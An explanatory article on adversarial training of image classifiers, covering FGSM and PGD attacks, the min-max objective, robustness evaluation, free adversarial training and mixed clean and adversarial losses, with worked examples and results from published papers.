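# Adversarial Training with FGSM and PGD: Mixed Clean and Adversarial Losses and the Smoothness of Decision Boundaries

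## What are adversarial examples, and what does adversarial training change?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled images. Adversarial training alters those images while the classifier is learning. It searches for the changes that most increase the classifier's error, among those too small to matter to a person. The classifier then learns from the altered images, sometimes together with the originals.

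Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could change a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different training images. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Much of the later research has used two small datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck).

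### Scores, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers and the output is a list of ten. The scores also depend on the network's parameters θ, which training adjusts.

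To adjust them, training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are, and the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log( exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

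Training goes through the data in minibatches of perhaps a hundred images, because computing the loss over the whole dataset before every adjustment would be slow. For each minibatch, it computes the average loss and the gradient of that average with respect to θ, which gives the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent then moves θ a short way in the opposite direction before training continues with the next minibatch. The same method can compute the gradient with respect to the input while θ stays fixed, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel. Most attacks start from this input gradient.

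The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so an arbitrarily small change to the input can alter the prediction. An input's margin is its distance from the nearest point of that boundary. A low loss on a clean image, meaning an unaltered one from the dataset, is poor evidence of a large margin. Multiplying every score in the example above by ten lowers the loss on the first class from 0.41 to almost zero without changing any prediction or moving the boundary.

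### How small is a small change?

An adversarial example is an input changed within a fixed limit to raise the classifier's loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) and other papers about attacks also require that the classifier get the changed input wrong. The broader definition suits training better because adversarial training uses every changed input it produces, including those the network still classifies correctly.

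The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change to an input, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The inputs within ε of x make up the ε-ball around x, which is a box under the ℓ∞ norm.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common CIFAR-10 budget, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, lets each value move up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in an image can move at once, each in its own direction, and if they all move the full eight levels, the result lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the original. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, which lets an attacker move every value by about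 2.3 levels or a single value by half its range.

Neither norm models human vision well. A photograph rotated by two degrees looks the same to a person, though many of its pixel values change by far more than eight levels. Norm balls are popular because they are easy to define and search.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. In high dimensions, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. Early guesses had instead blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

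Take a two-class linear classifier with score s = w·x + b, which predicts one class when s is positive and the other when it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the most damaging choice moves every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the small contributions then pull the same way, and the score shifts by

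ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Changing each of an image's n pixels by at most ε can shift a linear model's output by up to εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For fixed ε and m, the maximum shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.02, the budget is 8/255 and the clean score is +1. With 100 inputs, the attacker can move the score by only about 0.06, too little to change the prediction. With 3,072 inputs, the attacker can move it by 1.93, which lowers the score to −0.93 and flips the prediction. This comparison holds the clean score at +1 in both cases. That score could also grow with the number of inputs, but there is no reason to expect a natural image to line up with the weights as perfectly as the attacker's perturbation does. Random noise of the same size is almost harmless because most of the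 contributions cancel. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is 0.035, about 55 times smaller than the attacker's.

The toy case also shows that robustness depends on the choice of norm. The image's ℓ∞ margin is its score divided by ‖w‖₁, or about 4.2/255. This is well below the standard ℓ∞ budget, so an attack within that budget can change the classifier's prediction. The image's ℓ2 margin is about 0.90, above the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so no attack within that budget can change the prediction.

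Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether deep networks share the weakness by attacking them as if they were linear, using a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, an ε of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network for all ten digits, it produced an 89.4% error rate, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When the deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model. This was a further hint that deep networks share the weakness of linear ones.

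This is good evidence that linear behaviour explains many of the mistakes, though Goodfellow and colleagues said that it does not explain all of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.5% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to eight levels. If the loss were exactly linear across that ε-ball, no ℓ∞ attack could beat FGSM, so the loss must curve enough within it to make PGD much stronger than FGSM.

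### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss on the data:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Nothing in that formula refers to the neighbourhood of x. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) put it in the MIT course notes *Lecture 11*, adversarial examples reflect a disconnect between what the training procedure optimises and what people expect the model to pick up along the way. The remedy is to write the neighbourhood into the objective:

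minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the min-max problem, which Mądry and colleagues took from the older field of robust optimisation and made the standard formulation of adversarial training. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the perturbation that most increases the loss on a given input while the network is held fixed. In the outer minimisation, training changes the network so that even these worst losses are small.

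For the linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. With class labels y = +1 or −1, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)), and the worst loss in the ε-ball is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − ys)). For the image with the score of +1, these losses are 0.31 and 1.26. Scaling the classifier up or down cannot make it classify the image correctly throughout the ball, because ys and ε‖w‖₁ change in proportion. Adversarial training has to raise the ℓ∞ margin, ys/‖w‖₁, above ε. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this differs from penalising large weights, because the adversarial penalty fades once an example has a comfortable margin, while a weight penalty still applies.

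Deep networks have no such formula for the worst point in the ball, so adversarial training uses FGSM or PGD, which find a bad point without guaranteeing that it is the worst one. If the true maximum loss around an image were below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class would have a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no point in it could be misclassified. But a search that stops at a loss of 0.5 shows only that the maximum is at least 0.5, so a misclassified point may still exist. For this reason, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, list the lack of formal guarantees among the drawbacks of adversarial training, although they call it the most effective empirical defence.

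The min-max problem also has no separate term for clean images. Each clean image is the centre of its ball, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, but following the formula exactly means training only on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained on an equally weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The results below come from training only on PGD examples, using a wide CIFAR-10 network and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

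| Test images | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after pure adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 3.5% | 45.8% |

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered test images (clean accuracy) by about 8 percentage points and raised its accuracy against PGD by about 42 points.

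### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The number means little without the attack, since the adversarially trained network in the table scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, with the same weights and the same ε. Every such figure is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the share of images with no misclassified point anywhere in the ball, so a better attack can only lower the figure.

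Retesting a defence with different attacks sometimes greatly lowers its measured robust accuracy. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the output change abruptly under tiny input changes, so the gradient becomes useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradients no longer lead to them, a problem called gradient masking. The defence's inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein (2020) retested it for *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, one gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples, while a random search that ignores gradients reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

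Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth is a random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had recommended this kind of scoring, which uses the best attack for each image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

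AutoAttack has since become the default test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. In a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. The averages over 98 models were 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust.

A defence can do well on a fixed test only because it happens to suit that test, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks against thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing these attacks cannot be automated.

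Some defences add a dummy class for each real class, steer adversarial examples into the dummy, and then count a dummy prediction as the matching real class. AutoAttack pushes images away from the true class and into its dummy, so the defence still counts them as correctly classified. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks the true class and its dummy together, which reduced the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52%.

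### Smoother, safer, better?

Explanations of why adversarial training works tend to conflate three claims. One is that it makes the decision boundary smoother. Mądry and colleagues suggested the opposite, that separating boxes around the data points may require a considerably more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. The smoothness claim sounds natural because the method trains the model to keep its prediction constant across a ball around each input.

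Adversarial training could make a network both smoother and more robust without the smoothness causing the robustness. Smoothness by itself also guarantees little of value. Khan and colleagues note that the most stable function is a constant, which is useless for prediction.

The remaining claim is that adversarially trained networks learn better features, meaning internal patterns that generalise better to new data. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible early sign of this when they trained a digit classifier with a loss that weighted clean and adversarial examples equally. The classifier's weights became more localised and easier to interpret, but weights that are easier to interpret may not generalise any better.

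## How does a training loop generate adversarial examples for each minibatch?

Before each weight update, adversarial training searches the ε-ball around every image in the minibatch for a point where the loss is high. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through them require five million searches. Each search has to be fast, so in practice it takes a few steps guided by the input gradient.

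### One step: FGSM

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear near the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This has the same form as the linear classifier's score, with g in place of the weights. The most damaging perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget therefore moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

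δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. The size of gᵢ has no effect on δᵢ. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the pixel that affects it most, because moving one pixel doesn't limit how far the others can move.

Under an ℓ2 budget, however, a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest, so the best step points along the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise in loss is ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. If g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the ℓ∞ step is (1, −1) and the ℓ2 step is (0.6, −0.8).

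### Several steps: PGD

The linear approximation gets worse with distance from the image. PGD therefore takes shorter steps, of size η, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁰ = a random point in the ε-ball around x

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The method is called projected gradient descent because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative. The projection Π moves any point outside the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips every value to within ε of its original. The ℓ2 version steps by η · g/‖g‖₂ and shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

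The result also has to be a valid image, so the loop clips pixel values to the allowed range. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a dark pixel stored as 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. Clipping never moves a value further from its original, because the original is already in the allowed range, so the image stays inside the ball. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) includes the restriction to valid pixel values in the min-max problem itself.

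An earlier version of the method, used in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), starts the search from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point, so the search takes a different path each time training returns to the same image. For that reason they saw no benefit in running several searches per minibatch. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used clean starts for 20% of the minibatches and random starts for the rest.

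On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two pixel levels each, with a budget of eight levels in either direction. Each pixel's allowed range is therefore 16 levels wide, and moving up to 14 levels is enough for most pixels to reach either end from a random start.

Training loops now usually keep ε fixed, although there was some early disagreement about this. Kurakin and colleagues, who trained on one-step attacks, found that a fixed ε made networks robust only to perturbations of that size, and they recommended drawing a random ε for each image. By contrast, the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues did at least as well against smaller perturbations as against the size used in training.

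### The loop, step by step

The pseudocode below uses a composite loss, in which α is the weight on the clean images.

```
1. Draw a minibatch of images x with labels y.
2. Freeze the weights θ.
3. Set δ to zero (FGSM) or to random values in [−ε, ε] (PGD).
4. Repeat K times:
     a. Compute g, the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
     b. Replace δ with δ + η · sign(g) and clip each entry to [−ε, ε].
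     c. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range and adjust δ to match.
5. Save x_adv = x + δ as plain data, without the steps that produced it.
6. Clear all stored gradients and unfreeze θ.
7. Compute the minibatch average of
     α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y).
8. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to θ and update θ.
9. Return to line 1.
```

FGSM is the case K = 1 and η = ε. Setting α = 0.5 gives the equal weighting that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and α = 0 gives pure adversarial training.

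Line 6 prevents a common bug. Libraries such as PyTorch add each new gradient to those already stored, so weight gradients left over from the attack would otherwise be included in the update. The pseudocode does not specify whether the network runs in training or evaluation mode during the attack, which matters if it uses batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using statistics of the minibatch).

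### A worked example

In this example, a two-class logistic regression classifier has w = (3, −2) and b = 0. The input is x = (0.5, 0.2), its label is +1, and ε = 0.1.

The clean score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, so the clean loss is log(1 + exp(−1.1)) = 0.287. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.25, and the input gradient is −0.25 × w = (−0.75, 0.50). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which gives (0.4, 0.3). At this point, the score is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437. The classifier still gets the input right, but less confidently. With α = 0.5, the composite loss is (0.287 + 0.437)/2 = 0.362.

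The linear approximation gives an adversarial loss of 0.412, which is too low because the logistic loss curves upwards. But (0.4, 0.3) still has the highest loss of any point in the box, because the score is linear.

The weight gradient of the composite loss is (−0.133, −0.078). With a learning rate of 1 and b held at zero, the update gives w = (3.133, −1.922) and lowers the composite loss on the same two points to 0.339.

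PGD would find the same adversarial example as FGSM. In a linear model, the input gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every step moves toward the same corner of the box, and clipping keeps the example there. With steps of 0.025, PGD moves from a random start at (0.58, 0.14) to (0.4, 0.3) in eight steps. Taking more than one step can improve on FGSM only if the signs of the gradient change inside the box.

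### Why the loop needs new examples for every update

In the worked example, the worst corner stays the same until a weight changes sign. If the second weight became positive, the worst corner would move to (0.4, 0.1), and the old value of 0.3 would raise the score. A deep network has thousands of input gradients whose signs can change during training. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore generated new examples against the current model throughout training.

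Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% on seven-step PGD examples built against itself, but 86.0% on examples built against a copy trained in the standard way, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. This suggests that if a network trained only on a fixed set of adversarial examples made at the start, those examples might end up barely harder for it than clean images.

That comparison used two separately trained networks, and the pattern does not always hold. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples, its error rate was 19.6% on examples built against the original network, slightly higher than the 17.9% on new examples built against the retrained one. This result was an early hint of problems with one-step training.

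### Why no gradient passes through the attack

The adversarial example depends on the weights, so changing θ affects the adversarial loss both directly and by changing x_adv. The loop ignores the change in x_adv. For FGSM, including it would not alter the gradient, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried smooth perturbations, which let training account for how the perturbations change with the weights. These had a much weaker regularising effect, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

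Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives a more general justification. If the loss is smooth and has a single worst perturbation δ*, then

∇_θ [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), treating δ* as a constant

A small change in θ may move the worst perturbation slightly, but near a maximum that movement barely changes the loss. The worked example confirms the formula, since differentiating the exact worst-case loss, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x)), gives −0.354 × (0.4, 0.3), the same as the weight gradient at the fixed adversarial example.

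Adversarial training of deep networks does not meet the theorem's conditions. Many networks contain ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a zero gradient for the weights, which stalls training.

Even when the maximum is found exactly, a training step may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had argued from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case example would lower it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which several perturbations tie for the worst loss. If the weight gradients at two of them point in partly opposite directions, a step against one gradient raises the loss at the other perturbation,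 so the worst-case loss rises however small the step is.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But standard PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they said current theory could not explain why. The case for the usual update is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

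### How reliable is the search?

PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor local maximum and produce an easy training example. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on standard and adversarially trained networks, starting from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and stopping when the loss levelled off.

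The searches ended at many different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two maxima, so they were separate peaks, but it stayed much higher along the whole line than at a random point. The peaks were almost the same height, with no outliers. Adversarial training made all of them much lower.

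One search gives nearly as high a loss as the best of many, so training can reasonably save compute by using a single random start per image. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

However, ten images are a small sample, and as they acknowledged, the experiment cannot rule out isolated peaks that are much higher. Similar losses can also lead to different predictions near the point where the classifier changes its answer. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, using 20 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the attack's success depended on the starting point for nearly 3% of the test images. The starting point mattered less on CIFAR-10. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that ten restarts lowered the accuracy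 of a PGD-trained network only from 45.84% to 45.53%.

### Counting the cost

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the derivatives. Standard training uses one of each per update. Pure adversarial training uses two of each with FGSM and K + 1 of each with K-step PGD, so 10-step PGD takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per update.

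A composite loss normally adds one more forward and backward pass for the clean images. FGSM starts at the clean image, so its first forward and backward pass can in principle also supply the clean loss and its weight gradient. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tried a simple form of this reuse, training became unstable, possibly because of batch normalisation. Kurakin and colleagues saved time by replacing only half of each minibatch with one-step adversarial examples, which raises the number of image passes by half instead of doubling it.

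The attack's backward passes can take less compute than ordinary ones because they can skip the weight gradients. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *Feature Denoising* used 30 attack steps. Training its baseline network took about 38 hours on 128 GPUs.

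### "Free" adversarial training

A backward pass can compute the weight gradient and the input gradient together. PGD training uses only the input gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient during the update. Shafahi and colleagues designed "free" adversarial training to use both gradients from every backward pass.

The method trains on the same minibatch m times in a row. In each replay, one forward and one backward pass at x + δ give the gradients with respect to the weights and the input. The method uses the weight gradient to update θ, moves δ by ε along the sign of the input gradient, and then clips δ. The next replay starts from the updated θ and δ. After m replays, training moves to the next minibatch but keeps the last δ as its starting point, even though the images are different. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in standard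 training.

This saves time but makes the search less careful. The weights change after every attack step, so each step follows a gradient from a slightly older network. With a large m, the network also trains longer on one minibatch before moving to other images.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using only adversarial examples in the loss:

| Training | Passes of each kind per update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
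|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 min |
| Free, m = 2 | 1 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 min |
| 7-step PGD | 8 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |

With eight replays, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. It was less robust than PGD training on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. Free training with four replays (m = 4) reached 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while training on two-step PGD reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long.

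A later comparison on CIFAR-10 was also less favourable to free training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained over twenty methods with the same network and schedule and tested them with AutoAttack. Free training scored 44.34% and took 1,979 seconds, while basic PGD training scored 44.33% and took 6,954 seconds. PGD training scored 50.49% when they kept a running average of the weights, which took hardly any extra time. Their setup includes weight averaging for the fast methods, so 50.49% is the fairer figure to compare with free training's score.

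Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train its robust models, and *SORA* (2026) included it as a baseline.

### Current practice

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the usual attack during training is ten PGD steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. The steps can add up to 20/255, more than the 16/255 width of the allowed box, so the attack can reach any corner of the box from any starting point in it. Bartoldson and colleagues called ten-step attacks common practice in 2024, and papers from 2026 use the same settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) used them with three different training losses, and *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) used them to train small networks with guidance from a larger robust one. *SDM* (2026) tested a new attack on defences trained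 with these settings.

Researchers take fewer steps on ImageNet to save computation. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) used ten steps on the CIFAR datasets but two on ImageNet. It followed *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which trained with two steps of a PGD variant that sets its step size automatically.

One-step attacks have also become competitive again, with extra terms or better starting points to prevent the failures of plain FGSM training. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 comparison, the most robust one-step method reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,937 seconds of training, less than half the time that PGD training with weight averaging took.

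Pan (2026) raised the one-step result to 50.45% in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. The method applies the classification loss to the clean images and penalises differences between the network's scores on the clean and adversarial versions of each image. The additional forward pass on the clean images makes it slower than the strongest two-pass methods. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for those methods and about two hours for PGD training.

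## What does adding a clean loss to the adversarial loss do?

A network trained only on adversarial examples usually loses some accuracy on clean images, and the obvious remedy is to put the clean images back into the loss. The composite loss from the training loop, α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y), does this, and it can be rearranged as

composite loss = L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · [ L(θ, x_adv, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

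The bracket is the extra loss that the attack causes on that image. In this form the clean loss always has full weight, and α only sets the strength of a penalty on sensitivity to the attack. For a small ε, the extra loss is about ε‖g‖₁, so the term penalizes the size of the input gradient g.

In the logistic regression example, the clean loss was 0.287 and the attack added a penalty of 0.150. Standard training (α = 1) gives this penalty a weight of 0, an equal mixture gives it 1/2, and pure adversarial training (α = 0) gives it 1. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale to compare the three methods. Pure adversarial training therefore still includes the clean loss, and mixing in clean images weakens the penalty. The penalty would be useless on its own, because a constant function makes it zero.

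The choice of α matters only if the network cannot do well on both clean and adversarial images. If it could bring the worst-case loss close to zero on every training image, the clean loss would be close to zero too, and training would favour that network at every α below 1. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which no classifier can do well on both. The inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it misclassify any input by pushing that input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. If the composite loss counted errors, the first classifier would score 1 − α and the second 1/2, so the first would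 have the lower loss only when α is above 1/2.

The nominal weights also understate how much the adversarial examples affect each update. With cross-entropy, an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently produces almost no gradient. In the logistic regression example, the loss changes with the score at a rate of 0.25 for the clean input and 0.354 for the adversarial one, so at α = 0.5 the clean input contributes 41% of the combined rate. The imbalance would be much larger in a deep network that fits its clean images almost perfectly.

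### The first results, with equal weights

Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally and didn't tune the weighting, because their first guess worked well enough. Their MNIST classifier already used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. Adding FGSM examples lowered its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test images.

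They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training based on the error on adversarial validation images. Five runs averaged 0.782% test error, compared with 1.14% for the large network without adversarial training. The error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the FGSM error at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbations mattered.

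These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The 0.782% was the best result reported for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, but it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%. FGSM is also a weak test of robustness. The experiment shows what adversarial examples add to clean training, but without a run at α = 0 it can't show what clean images add to adversarial training.

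### Replacing images or pairing them

Kurakin and colleagues took the mixture to ImageNet with a loss that sets the number and the weight of the adversarial images separately. For a minibatch of m images, k of them adversarial, the loss is

[ (sum of L over the m − k clean images) + λ · (sum of L over the k adversarial images) ] / (m − k + λk)

They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The clean images therefore have 16/(16 + 0.3 × 16), or about 77%, of the weight.

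Clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%, and in a deeper network from 78.7% to 78.1%. The training attack took a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which keeps the true label from leaking into the perturbation. Accuracy against that attack at ε = 16/255 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy against a multi-step version was 1.5%, so the training added very little real robustness.

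In this design the 16 adversarial images replace their originals, so each image appears in only one version. Goodfellow and colleagues' loss pairs every image with its own perturbed copy. If the images to perturb are chosen at random, and ignoring batch normalisation, the two designs have the same average loss over many minibatches for a given α. But replacing the originals should make the updates noisier, because each minibatch combines clean images with perturbed versions of different images. Replacement takes less computation, but it also rules out any penalty that compares the network's outputs on two versions of the same image.

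*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) combines the two designs. It runs PGD only on selected images but computes the clean loss over the whole minibatch, partly to stop the network from overfitting to the selected images. Its λ multiplies the clean loss, whereas Kurakin and colleagues' λ multiplies the adversarial loss, so λ values from different papers are not comparable.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of adversarial images in the minibatch:

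| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images were enough for most of the gain. If λ stayed at 0.3, they had only about 4% of the weight, which suggests that a few high-loss images can strongly influence training. Going from 16 to 32 adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and added almost nothing to the gain, but this comparison also used only one-step attacks.

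### Mixed-minibatch PGD and logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used mixed-minibatch PGD, which minimises the sum of the clean loss and the PGD loss. This sum is twice the composite loss with α = 0.5. They reported that this worked better than solving the min-max problem literally and helped to maintain clean accuracy, but their main comparisons did not include pure adversarial training. On ImageNet, mixed-minibatch PGD reached 3.9% accuracy against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class.

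Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give a clean image and its perturbed copy the same label, but not to treat them as more alike than any two images of that class. Adversarial logit pairing adds a third term to the loss, which penalizes the squared difference between the network's scores (logits) on the two versions. With this term, the reported ImageNet accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%.

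The jump in accuracy disappeared under stronger attacks. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The attack made the model assign 98.6% of the images to the class the researchers had chosen. Plots showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface around test images bumpier, and the attack needed more steps to climb it.

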